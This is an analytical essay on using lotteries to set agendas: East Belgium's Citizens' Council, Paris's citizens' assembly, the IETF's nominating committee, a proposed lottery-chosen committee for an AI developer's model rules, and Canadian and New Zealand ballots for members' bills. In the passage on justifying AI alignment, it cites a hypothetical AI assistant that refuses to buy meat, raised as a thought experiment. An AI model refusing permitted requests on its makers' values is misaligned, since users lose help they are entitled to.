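Belgium's German-speaking region, East Belgium, has about 77,000 inhabitants and a parliament with powers including education and health. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to set up a permanent system in which a Citizens' Council of 24 people picks a topic and formulates a question. A separate citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot for that topic alone, hears experts and writes recommendations. The Council then follows up the results with politicians. A small secretariat within the parliament's administration organises the work.

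Council members are also drawn by lot, from former assembly members, so they already know how the process works. Under the original rules they served for 18 months, and a third of them left every six months. Now the eight longest-serving members leave after each assembly. The Council chooses topics by consensus or, if it can't agree, by a two-thirds majority. The first Council was chosen differently because no assembly had met yet. The six parties in parliament appointed one member each, six more came from an earlier citizens' panel on childcare, and a lottery among residents filled the other 12 places. Party appointees made up a quarter of the Council that handled the first topics.

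Any two Council members could suggest a topic, as could any resident with 100 signatures. The government and each party group could do so up to three times a year. A topic had to fall within the region's powers unless the parliament's Bureau, where the party groups settle the parliamentary agenda, allowed an exception. Under Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft's *Themenaufruf*, a call for topics, a topic should also be a problem with several possible solutions and cannot be a yes-or-no question.

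In 2019 residents suggested 23 topics, ranging from transport to political reform. The Council judged 13 of them relevant and within the region's powers, and opened these for signatures. Only two, care and inclusive education, got the required 100 signatures, according to Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2022) in *From citizens to parliamentarians, and back*. They became the subjects of the first two assemblies. The threshold was only about 0.13% of the population, close to the share that the UK Parliament requires before it considers a debate, yet it left exactly as many topics as the Council needed.

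Parliament has since changed several of the rules. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system produced six assemblies in its first five years, and that parliament dropped the 100-signature rule because topics rarely met it. Any topic from the public is now eligible, but at least one topic has to come from the Bureau. Members of parliament had asked for more contact with the citizens and for a way to get advice on coming priorities. Pesch reported for the broadcaster BRF that the Council would be able to choose from three proposals.

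The original rules allowed one to three assemblies a year, but the staff and the Council couldn't follow up several sets of recommendations at once. The law now therefore provides for five assemblies in each parliamentary term, or about one a year. Follow-up is slow. The sixth assembly submitted its recommendations on pupils' emotional skills in November 2024, and the final report passed the full parliament in March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III*. With one topic a year, an urgent subject that comes second has to wait.

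Velghe and colleagues have observed the project from the beginning, and two of them, Niessen and Reuchamps, belonged to the expert group that designed it. They have some reason to present it favourably, but they also warn that parliament's control over the agenda will need watching.

The eighth assembly finished its work on land-use planning in autumn 2026. For 2027, the Council has asked all residents to suggest topics and vote on them by 18 December, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*. A resident without a mailing list may find this easier than collecting signatures, since the Council publicises all the suggestions together.

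### What became of the recommendations

The committee and the minister responsible must answer every recommendation and give reasons for any refusal. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies*, classified the answers to the first two assemblies:

| Answer | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
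| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 9 |

Some of the changes were large. The care assembly wanted several training courses for carers, with easy transfers between them. Politicians feared that this would lower the quality of training, and instead proposed easier access for people who already had a basic qualification. They refused some recommendations for reasons such as the region lacking the power to act or another recommendation already covering the same point. Covid disrupted both assemblies and reduced attendance, so these results may understate what the system can do. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* describes a clearer success. In 2022 an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group asked for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

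### Who could manipulate the process?

*What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics* (2025), a study by Nino Junius in the *European Political Science Review*, examines where powerful groups could steer the system. In spring 2023, Junius interviewed 17 people (ten assembly members, four Council members, two of the system's designers and one parliamentary official). He also used internal documents and news reports. He studied how open the process was to manipulation, not how often anyone had manipulated it.

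The main weakness was the secretariat, which had gained far more influence than the designers intended:

| Task | On paper | In practice, by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | The Council decides | The Council decides, often following the secretariat |
| Choosing experts | The Council decides | The secretariat compiles a list, and the Council had always accepted it |
| Following up | The Council monitors politicians | The secretariat monitors them and reports to the Council |

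Nobody seems to have seized this power. Council members met once a month for a small fee, found the decisions daunting at first, and were grateful for the help they requested from the staff. One admitted that the Council would have great difficulty noticing if the secretariat skewed the choice of experts. Velghe and colleagues describe a more active Council, whose members now arrange meetings with ministers and sit in on committees. Perhaps the Council grew more confident after 2023, or perhaps the observers judge it more generously than its members do.

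The choice of experts affects which subjects an assembly discusses. In the first assembly, about eight issues had come up by the end of the second day. The editorial group kept four themes and dropped the issues for which no expert had appeared.

Junius also found weaknesses in what happened after the deliberation. Many assembly members were too tired to present their recommendations in parliament, and the few who went were mostly older, highly educated men. The media paid little attention, so people outside the process were unlikely to notice if politicians adopted only the recommendations they liked.

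Some safeguards worked. When assembly members and observing academics complained that a facilitator steered the discussion too much, the Council replaced him. Members thought that bribing a few of them would achieve little, because everyone has an equal say. The Council has never used its right to exclude an assembly member with a conflict of interest. The official Junius interviewed found it reassuring that the secretariat answers to both the Council and parliament.

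That last safeguard probably protects the process better against lobbyists than against parliament, which employs the secretariat's staff. Most interviewees had never thought about manipulation before the interview, so their not reporting any is only weak evidence that there was none.

### Paris and its formal powers

The Paris city council set up a permanent citizens' assembly in 2021. Its 100 members are drawn by lot and serve for about a year. The same people choose subjects and write proposals, whereas East Belgium separates the two jobs. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, since the second assembly 80 members have come from the electoral roll, 15 have been residents from outside the EU, and 5 have been aged 16 or 17.

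On paper, the assembly has more power than East Belgium's bodies. Its members can put questions to the city council, submit formal requests and draft a resolution, the city's equivalent of a bill. The member of the city executive responsible for public participation then introduces it.

The second assembly used this right on homelessness. A working group spent eight months on the subject, holding about 30 hearings and making site visits. Members then worked with city officials and the executive to put their measures into legal form, and the full assembly approved the text. The council adopted it in 2024. But the members had picked homelessness from three topics that the mayor's side suggested.

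In 2025 the council adopted the third assembly's 20 measures on residents' powers, including one to create similar assemblies in the city's districts. It had also adopted all four requests and the draft resolution from the first assembly. In East Belgium, by contrast, politicians fully supported only 8 of 44 recommendations. The Paris members may have written more practical proposals because they worked with officials, or they may have learned early what the executive would accept. Either could lead to the same outcomes, but a record of the measures that members dropped while working with officials, and why, would help to tell the two apart.

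### Why influence returns to officials

Members who choose one topic out of three have a real choice, but officials still control which topics are left off the list. Suppose ten topics deserve attention and officials want to avoid four of them. They can list any three of the other six and let the members choose freely. The members will see no pressure, and the four topics will never come up.

Officials can have good reasons for wanting a say in the agenda. In East Belgium, early recommendations often asked for things that already existed or were too vague to become law. Politicians are also more likely to use advice on a subject they are already working on. Gebauer and colleagues note that the third assembly was the first whose subject matched the political agenda, and that later assemblies wrote better recommendations. Facilitators and procedures changed at about the same time, so it is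 hard to tell how much the choice of subject helped. East Belgium could eventually compare results on topics chosen by the Bureau with results on topics from residents, but at one assembly a year it will need a decade or more to learn much.

The other reason is that members lack time. A member with a job and a monthly meeting depends on staff who do the work full time. Stronger legal rights don't help much if members have no time to use them. East Belgium's Council had the formal right to choose its own experts, but it approved someone else's list every time.

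Politicians can also abolish the whole body. Madrid had a council chosen by lot in 2019, and a new government closed it. East Belgium's council has a legal basis, a budget and permanent staff, and has survived an election.

### The lottery behind internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has used a lottery for decades. Every year, volunteers chosen by lot form a nominating committee that selects people for the organisation's leadership, including members of its steering group. The steering group approves the charters of working groups, and so decides which subjects the organisation takes up.

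The committee has ten voting members. Volunteers qualify by taking part in the organisation's work, for example by attending three of its last five meetings. A non-voting chair, appointed by the head of the non-profit Internet Society, runs the draw. The chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and announces which future public numbers will decide the result, such as the winning numbers in a named lottery. Once those numbers are out, a published formula turns them into ten names. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the chair can't secretly redraw until a convenient group appears.

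No more than two voting members may have the same main employer. Large technology companies can encourage their staff to volunteer. Without the limit, a company that employed 60 of 200 volunteers would win three or more of the ten seats about 62% of the time.

Committee members can't choose themselves for the posts the committee fills. Other bodies in the organisation, or the Internet Society's board, must confirm each choice. If they reject one, the committee has to find someone else.

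The precedent shows that a technical organisation can hand an important choice to a lottery for many years. It's a weaker guide to representing the public, because the volunteers are insiders who already know the work. An AI developer could copy the verifiable draw as it is and the limit on employers with small changes.

### A committee for model rules

An agenda committee for a developer's model rules could choose six topics a year for public votes, settle the wording of each question, and add options that participants or petitioners have proposed. Its members would not decide the results of the votes.

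Its size should depend mainly on whether somebody in the room is likely to raise a neglected subject. The chance that at least one member of a random group holds a given view is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of the population holding it and n is the number of members:

| Members | View held by 5% | View held by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 72% |
| 24 | 71% | 92% |
| 48 | 91% | 99% |

A committee of 24 seems a reasonable compromise, since 48 people would need smaller groups for most of their discussions. But a lone member can't do much under a two-thirds rule. A better rule would let any four members who agree on a topic claim one of the six places, with each member supporting only one claim. If 20% of the population held a view, there would then be about a three in four chance that at least four members shared it.

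A worldwide lottery of 24 would pick about four people from India, four from China and one from the United States. A developer could instead reserve seats for regions where people use the product, and would need interpreters. Either way, 24 people cannot represent the world in detail. Whether such a group has the right to set an agenda at all is a separate question.

Members could serve for 18 months, with a third leaving every six months, as in East Belgium's original rules. At least half should come directly from the public, because a committee drawn entirely from the developer's earlier exercises would consist of people who had volunteered twice. Nobody who works for an AI developer or holds a large stake in one should be eligible, and an outside body should decide disputed cases.

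With one seven-hour meeting and five hours of reading a month, each member would work 144 hours a year. East Belgium pays €64 for a meeting of under four hours and double for a longer one, or about €18 an hour for a seven-hour meeting. A developer should pay more, because it wants members to check the work of professionals. At $50 an hour, 24 members would cost about $173,000 a year, which is little for a company that trains large models.

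The committee would save other people's time. If it had assigned three members to read each of the 1,127 submissions to the 2023 chatbot exercise, at 20 seconds per reading, the work would have taken each committee member about 47 minutes. With 100,000 submissions it would take each member about 70 hours, so members would have to read a random sample and rely on software for the rest.

Three or four staff could support the committee. An independent organisation should employ them, and the members should be able to dismiss them. Junius's findings suggest that staff may propose some of the experts, but members should have to find at least a third themselves, with time set aside for it. Otherwise the staff's list is likely to become the final one. A few former members, drawn by lot, could review the staff's work once a year, much as Bouricius's Oversight Council would.

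Members also need information that the public doesn't have, including drafts of new rules, figures on user complaints, reports of serious incidents, and proposals that the developer postponed. They would have to keep some of this confidential, especially details that could help someone misuse a model. The developer should answer requests within a fixed time and publish its reason whenever it refuses one.

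The developer will want to suggest topics too, and it will sometimes know about a problem before anyone else. It could choose one of the six topics, which would be labelled with its name. Members should choose the other five before they hear the developer's suggestion, so that it doesn't become the starting point for their list.

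## Is it legitimate to let people chosen by lot set the agenda?

A committee of 24 people chosen by lot would decide which questions about an AI model millions of others can vote on, even though nobody elected the committee. Political theorists have mostly debated lotteries as a way to fill a parliament, which they call lottocracy. Some of the objections to lottocracy are much weaker when the people chosen only set the agenda, but at least one is stronger.

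### Nobody can vote them out

Landa and Pevnick (2020) argue in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that elections let voters replace bad representatives and give the rest a reason to act in voters' interests. A lottery does neither. Members will leave office however well they perform, and everyone else has to accept what they decide.

Suppose a trade association becomes known for offering well-paid jobs to former committee members who voted its way. It doesn't have to promise anything, because current members can see what happened to their predecessors. An elected politician who voted its way in the hope of a job would risk losing the next election, but a member chosen by lot doesn't face re-election.

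Landa and Pevnick consider three safeguards and find problems with all of them. Members may be public-spirited, but those who turn down the jobs bear the cost alone. The system could punish misconduct, but then cautious people would decline to serve and the body would no longer resemble the population. Advocates hope that this resemblance will protect the public, since a law that suits most members probably suits most people. But holding office gives members interests that other people don't share, such as raising their own pay.

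Long terms give lobbyists time to cultivate members, but short terms leave members dependent on permanent staff, who can also delay anything they dislike until the members have gone. East Belgium's Citizens' Council fits the concern about dependence on staff, because its secretariat came to choose the experts.

Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, objects that lottocracy necessarily creates social and political inequalities that democracies avoid. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that one prominent case for lawmaking by lot would, if it worked, also justify handing decisions to advanced AI. Slater thinks this case neglects the need for a society to authorise certain decisions if it is to govern itself.

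### Deferring to people who resemble you

In a 2015 article, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objected that letting bodies chosen by lot shape policy requires everyone else to defer to them blindly. Advocates say that such a body mirrors the public and that discussion improves its members' opinions, but the more discussion changes those opinions, the less they match the public's.

Suppose that support for a proposal within an assembly rises from 40% to 60%, and no supporter changes sides. Two-thirds of the original opponents still oppose it. An opponent outside the assembly might reason that people like them probably kept their view even after hearing the evidence, so they have little reason to accept the result. Voters can at least choose a representative whose views they know.

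Lafont and Nadia Urbinati extended the criticism in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). Lafont does not reject these assemblies altogether. She accepts, for example, that a minority could use an assembly's conclusions to challenge majority opinion, and the public would still decide.

### Why agenda-setting may be the wrong job

Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, support wider use of lotteries but doubt that they suit agenda-setting. They respond to a proposal by John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright to fill one chamber of a legislature by lot, for terms of two or five years. Owen and Smith point out that Athens combined its lotteries with rapid rotation, and that modern assemblies usually work on a problem someone else has chosen.

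Agenda-setting can be divided into collecting ideas, filtering them and managing the list afterwards. Elected legislatures mostly leave these jobs to parties. In a body chosen by lot, staff could do them, which risks capture by officials. Experienced members could do them, but then they would have more say than the rest. Or members could form factions, which would bring back the party politics the lottery was supposed to avoid.

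Discussing an agenda also differs from discussing a single proposal, because an agenda has a limited number of places. Members have a reason to trade support to get their favourite subject chosen, and little reason to work hard on the winning subjects if it isn't. Owen and Smith would therefore have a body chosen by lot examine proposals that come from elsewhere. They propose a pool of 6,000 people, from which a lottery assigns groups of 150 to 300 to one issue each.

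Their historical case is weaker than it looks. They say that the Athenian Assembly set the agenda, though they admit this puts it "a little too simply". But they also say that the Council of 500, which was chosen by lot, prepared the Assembly's work, and Bouricius treats that as setting the agenda. They wrote before East Belgium began its experiment in 2019, which separates choosing the topic from discussing it, much as they recommend. The problems that followed were mostly dependence on staff, not vote-trading. They had called for trials of separate agenda-setting bodies in lower-risk settings, and East Belgium's is a reasonable example.

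### What defenders of the lottery reply

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher and the best-known advocate of lottocracy, argues that elections are themselves a route to capture, because candidates need money and fame, and winners need donors again for the next election. When he made the case in 2014, nearly half the members of the US Congress were millionaires. *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), an excerpt on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, argues that powerful interests cannot influence who is chosen by lot. It adds that bribery should be easier to detect, because members do not need to raise money.

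This reply deals with how people get into office, but Landa and Pevnick's example concerns what happens once they are there. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* raises the further problem that if the media can shape what voters believe, it can presumably also shape what people believe before a lottery picks them. Guerrero hopes that time spent learning from experts and advocates will correct this. That seems plausible for a narrow subject, where most people have no settled view, but less plausible for a heavily publicised one.

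*The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* (Jakobi, 2019) answers the objection about equality by arguing that an equal chance of selection is as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote. The argument works best in a small community. According to Owen and Smith, about a third of Athenian citizens served on the Council at some point in their lives. A committee of 24 that replaces eight members every six months would take in 800 people in 50 years, or one in 625,000 users of a chatbot with 500 million users. The lottery would still pick members impartially, but very few users could expect to serve.

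The political theorist Hélène Landemore emphasises a different advantage of random selection, that it brings together more kinds of experience than election does. This is useful in a body that has to notice which subjects are missing. Owen and Smith reply that a diverse group still doesn't know the full range of issues, so it needs some way to hear about issues that none of its members has encountered.

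Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), defends a narrower role for citizens chosen by lot. He would have them oversee decisions in which officials have a personal stake, such as the boundaries of their own constituencies, because officials are least trustworthy on these questions. An AI developer that decides which criticisms of its product go to a vote has a similar conflict of interest. On this view, the committee's most defensible power would be to check the developer's list of topics and add any that the developer had left out.

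### What changes when the body sets only the agenda

Lafont's objection is much weaker when the members only pick the questions, because outsiders then have to accept that a question is worth asking, but not that anyone's answer is right. British Columbia's citizens' assembly recommended an electoral system, but voters decided in 2005 whether to adopt it. About 58% supported it, and it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

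The philosopher Umbers accepts agenda-setting by people chosen by lot in at least one case. A comment on the Equality by Lot post *Umbers* (2019) quotes Umbers's doctoral dissertation, which proposes a citizens' assembly, modelled on British Columbia's, to review policies affecting people with cognitive disabilities and put reforms to referendums. Umbers calls this "perfectly consistent with the requirements of political equality".

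Landa and Pevnick are more cautious. They hold that agenda-setters have substantial legislative power, and they think British Columbia was a special case because it is not obvious in advance who will gain or lose from the choice of a voting system. Companies and interest groups could easily tell who would gain from many rules for AI models, such as rules on whether a chatbot may recommend a rival's product or how it describes a political party. A committee on model rules should therefore expect more lobbying than the British Columbia assembly faced.

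The objection that nobody can hold the members to account is stronger in one respect when they set the agenda. Voters can reject a bad proposal, but they may never find out about a subject the committee left off. Keeping a subject off can also take fewer people than putting one on. With 24 members and a two-thirds rule, it takes 16 votes to adopt a topic but only nine opponents to block it. If any four members can add a topic, a lobbyist who wants to block it would have to win over all but three of its supporters.

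These theorists compare lotteries with elections, but nobody elects the staff who write the rules at an AI company. Replacing them with people chosen by lot would not take away any democratic control that the public now has. Lever (2023), in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, thinks there may be good reasons to appoint legislative advisers instead of electing them or choosing them by lot. Elected politicians could make those appointments in a parliament, but in a company the developer would make them and so control the agenda again.

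Users have some control over a company because they can leave. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that its rules coerce nobody who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. If the assistant became the standard way to shop, its makers would need a justification for imposing their values. This suggests that the case for public control over the agenda is strongest for the developers that people find hardest to avoid.

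### Do the remedies work?

To make its omissions visible, the committee could be required to publish every topic it turned down in the curation log, with a sentence explaining why. In *Lottocracy and deliberative accountability*, Buchstein suggests that a deliberative idea of accountability, in which people answer for their decisions by justifying them, could make up for some weaknesses of the traditional idea. But members would still face no penalty for giving poor reasons.

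Bouricius's remedy, a petition that forces a topic onto the list, would work even if the committee were careless or captured. But the people who struggle to collect signatures may also be the people the committee overlooks. To help them, each public vote could end with a choice among the 20 most often suggested topics that the committee had rejected, with the winner taking one of the next year's places. This would take each voter a minute or two.

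Short terms reduce what a lobbyist can gain from any one member. Someone who serves for 18 months on a committee that picks six topics a year helps choose nine, and the public decides the result of each. Longer terms would make members less dependent on staff, and advocates of sortition disagree about this trade-off. In the comments on Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition*, one objected that Guerrero's three-year terms, at $100,000 a year, would turn members into insiders. Another replied that people on short terms end up under the control of the professionals around them. For an agenda committee, short terms seem better, because its members need less specialist knowledge than legislators do and can dismiss their staff.

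None of these measures authorises the committee in the first place. A public vote every three years on whether to keep it could do that. Voters still couldn't remove individual members, but they could abolish the committee, as East Belgium's elected parliament can abolish its Council. A high turnout requirement would make such a vote meaningless, as Facebook's 30% rule did to its user votes.

Somebody also has to write the first rules. Guerrero proposes separate Structural Assemblies, also chosen by lot, to set and revise the procedures of the others, but someone still has to design the first one. Steingrüber and Baum describe the same problem for any democratic method of choosing an AI's values, because the method rests on assumptions that some of the people affected could reasonably reject. A developer could have an outside organisation draft the initial rules, let them expire after two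 years, and have a second group chosen by lot write the replacement.

### Who accepts the invitation?

Most people picked by lot decline to serve, but the case for a lottery depends on their accepting. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households and got about 1,700 volunteers for 110 places, a response of around 6%.

Quotas can make the final group look like the population, but some ways of applying them are unfair to volunteers. Suppose organisers need one man and one woman, one under 40 and the other over. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, ten older women and ten younger men. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, while the older women and younger men can form 100 different pairs. If the organisers picked one of the 101 possible pairs at random, the younger woman would have a 1% chance of a place and each older woman about 10%. If they instead picked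 the younger woman and older man with a probability of 1/11, and otherwise drew one older woman and one younger man at random, all 22 volunteers would have the same chance, about 9%.

Bailey Flanigan and colleagues, in *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021), developed software that finds lotteries like the second one when there are hundreds of volunteers and many overlapping quotas. The software makes the volunteers' chances of being chosen as equal as the quotas allow. On data from ten assemblies, it was much fairer than the best earlier method, and organisers had already used it for more than 40 assemblies.

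The software can't do anything about people who never reply. This matters more for an agenda committee than for most assemblies, because the concerns of those people may go unmentioned. Suppose that 10% of the public holds a view but accepts invitations only a third as often as everyone else. They will make up 3.6% of volunteers, and the chance that a committee of 24 includes at least one of them falls from 92% to 58%.

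In Gastil and Wright's *Legislature by Lot* (2019), Dimitri Courant attributes part of the gap to people not thinking they are worthy of a seat. He proposes compulsory service, as for juries, which would also spread the burden. Landa and Pevnick think this would restrict freedom too much. A company couldn't compel anyone, so it would have to rely on good pay, childcare and repeated visits to people who had not replied. It should also publish the response rate for each group.

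### Does the public want this?

Jean-Benoit Pilet, Damien Bol and colleagues asked representative samples in 15 Western European countries whether it would be a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians (*Public Support for Deliberative Citizens' Assemblies Selected Through Sortition*, 2023). Support was highest among people with less education, people who felt less competent in politics, and people who distrusted elites. These groups include many of the people least likely to volunteer.

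People were also more supportive if they expected the assembly to make decisions they liked. Such support is a weak basis for legitimacy because it could disappear after the first unwelcome decision, though voters' trust in parliaments also tends to fall when their side loses.

The survey was about replacing politicians, which goes much further than setting an agenda. When the Pew Research Center asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany in late 2020 about assemblies that only make recommendations, large majorities said it was important for governments to create them. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the comparison is rough, but the results fit the idea that people accept a lottery more readily when someone else makes the final decision. Neither survey covered AI companies. A developer could test this by randomly dividing users into three groups,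 telling each that the questions had been picked by its staff, a panel of experts or a committee chosen by lot, and asking how fair they thought the process was.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global citizens' assembly on AI alongside local ones. Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, returned to the idea in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development of the most powerful systems.

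Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the AI race will continue because each company and government fears that the others will not slow down. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but those who doubt the others will cooperate go after hares.

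Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each developer, racing is worth 1 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. A developer should then slow down if it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is above one third. If it has five rivals and each is 80% likely to keep their word, the chance is about 32.8%, just below the threshold. If each is 90% likely, the chance is 59%. A modest rise in trust can therefore change everyone's decision without a world authority to enforce the slowdown.

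Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to rely on them. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

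The argument depends on everyone preferring the shared slowdown. No witness would change the mind of a government that would rather lead than be safe together. Members' independence would also be hard to protect, because some would go home afterwards to countries that punish dissent. Secret ballots would help a little. Members would also depend heavily on experts to judge whether a company had kept to its pace, which is the weakness Owen and Smith describe.

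*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a role that needs less technical knowledge. An assembly would set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and could later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. An agenda committee for model rules would need even less technical knowledge, and its mistakes would do less harm.

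### Whose committee would it be?

Voters can remove a parliament that sets up a lottery, but a developer's users don't form an electorate. They live under different governments, and many people a model affects don't use it at all. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but that is only about one person in eight.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the essay with Tang, Landemore accepts that a text based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. Landemore proposes that AI companies first use their chatbots to ask users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and draft a statement within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one. The global assembly, probably convened by the United Nations, could approve, amend or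 replace the text.

Landemore points out that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. But the excluded women lived in the same state and could campaign to change its laws. People who don't use a chatbot have no comparable claim on the company that makes it. The assembly chosen by lot would also come last and start from a draft written by the companies' own models, so the companies would have set much of its agenda. Choosing the assembly first and letting its members write the questions for the users would avoid this.

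The European Union faces a milder version of the problem, since it at least has a parliament and courts to which an assembly chosen by lot could be attached. In *Representing European citizens*, Bellamy responds to a proposal for a permanent European assembly of this kind. Bellamy shares the concern about disillusionment with elections but doubts that randomly selected citizens are the answer.

A developer could reduce the problem by drawing members from the general population in each region, including people who don't use its products, and by reporting public vote results by region. Landemore suggests a regional breakdown for the first stage too, since people in Africa and India may worry more about who controls their data, and less about individual privacy, than people in the West do. If the regions disagree, a worldwide majority has no obvious right to overrule any of them. The developer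 could then let the model follow different rules in different places, or leave the disputed rule out of the common text and say so.

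## What do rotating or opposing curators add?

A committee chosen by lot gets its authority from resembling the public. A developer could instead give control of the menu of options to curators who openly take sides, and limit the harm each can do. Under rotation, one curator controls the menu for a fixed period, then another takes over. Under opposition, rival curators work on the same menu, and each can add, challenge or remove options. No AI developer appears to have tried either design for its model rules, so the evidence comes from parliaments, the European Union, scientific disputes and cryptocurrency projects.

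### Equal chances, lopsided rounds

The standard model of changing proposers comes from *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989). In its simplest form, three members divide one unit of something valuable. A lottery picks one member to propose a division, which the others cannot amend. If two of the three vote for it, the game ends. Otherwise the lottery runs again with the same chances, and the delay doesn't reduce the unit's value.

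The members are alike, and they divide the whole unit in the end, so each expects one third from a new draw. A member will therefore accept an offer of one third. The proposer needs only one more vote, so offers one third to one partner, gives the other member nothing and keeps two thirds. Before the draw, each member has a one in three chance of being the proposer and a one in three chance of being the partner:

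1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3

Rotation gives each group an equal chance, but each round is still lopsided. If each round had a 12-place ballot, one group would fill eight places, its partner four and the third group none. The imbalance would even out over dozens of ballots, but that is little help to a group whose main concern comes up only once.

Amendments change the division. Suppose that after each proposal a second lottery picks one of the other two members, who either sends it to a vote or replaces it with a new one. The chosen partner will send it to a vote only if the offer is worth as much as becoming the proposer, which we can call V. The proposer then keeps 1 − V. Half the time the lottery picks the excluded member, who takes over as proposer, and the first proposer becomes an ordinary member with an expected share of (1 − V)/2. So

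V = ½(1 − V) + ½ × (1 − V)/2 = ¾(1 − V)

which gives V = 3/7. The proposer asks for 4/7 and offers the partner 3/7. This follows from the equations of Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, who reworked the original analysis of amendments.

A ban on proposing twice does more for the partner. Kim (2017), in *One Bite at the Apple*, studied a version in which a member whose proposal fails cannot propose again. If the first proposal fails, the next proposer can keep the whole unit, because the first proposer can no longer propose and will vote for a proposal that gives them nothing. Each of the other two members has an even chance of being the next proposer, so each will vote for the first proposal only if it gives them at least half.

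| Rule, with three members and no cost of waiting | Proposer | Partner | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amendments | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Amendments allowed | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 |
| No amendments, nobody proposes twice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

None of these rules gives the third member anything. Larger groups share more widely when they allow amendments, but they also take longer to agree. Britz and Gersbach calculate that with 51 patient members, amendments cut the proposer's share from 51% to 27% but delay agreement by about six rounds on average. If each round of delay halves the value of the prize, two thirds of the value is lost, and every member would expect to do better without amendments.

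Proposers take less for themselves than the model predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had groups of five students divide $25, which shrank by a fifth after each failed round. Without amendments, the model predicts that the proposer keeps $17, but successful proposers took $8.30 on average. They took $6.21 when the others could amend. Groups agreed in the first round 96% of the time without amendments and about 75% of the time with them.

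Fear of retaliation may explain part of this restraint. In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) analysed all the majority-rule experiments on the model up to 2018 and found that members punished failed proposers and their supporters in later rounds. Curators who serve one short term and never meet again would have less reason to fear retaliation.

### Lotteries for members' bills

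Governments control most of the agenda in parliaments like Canada's, but some of these parliaments choose at random which other members may propose a law. Since 2004, the Canadian House of Commons has listed members outside the government in random order, and they propose a bill or motion when their turn comes. Many never get a turn before the session ends.

The lottery gives researchers a natural experiment, because only luck separates the members who get a turn from those who don't. Loewen, Koop and colleagues (2014), in *A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success*, studied the first two parliaments and found that governing-party members who won the right to propose gained about 2.7 percentage points at the next election. Green and Sevi (2022), in *The effects of proposal power on incumbents’ vote share*, added four more parliaments, for 1,266 members in all, and the governing-party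 bonus fell to 0.06 points. The estimate for all members was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.6. Winning the lottery therefore seems to do little for a member's career, which is reassuring for anyone worried that rotating curators would use the post to promote themselves.

Members still want the power, and 573 of the 599 who drew a place high enough to use it did so. The House adopted 63% of the proposals from the governing party's members and only 23% of those from the opposition. A random order can get a minority's proposal heard, but the majority still decides whether to adopt it.

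New Zealand's parliament uses a lottery to pick bills instead of people. It sets aside every second Wednesday mainly for bills from members who are not ministers, and when a space opens on the list, it draws a new bill from a biscuit tin. The ballot replaced a first-come, first-served system in 1993. Williams and Indridason (2014), in *Luck of the Draw?*, counted 402 entries in the parliament of 2008–2011, of which 26 were drawn. Opposition members entered 4.85 times each on average and government members 1.43 times, as one would expect, since the government has other ways to get a bill debated. The version of the study published in 2017 also found that voters gave higher approval to local members whose bills had been drawn, so the Canadian result may not hold everywhere.

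Parliament passed few of these bills, 8 of 34 in 2002–2005 and 3 of 38 in 2005–2008. But the laws on same-sex marriage and voluntary euthanasia both began as bills in the tin, as the Inquirer reported, and their sponsors then campaigned to win over other members. A government that preferred to avoid these subjects could not simply keep them off the agenda.

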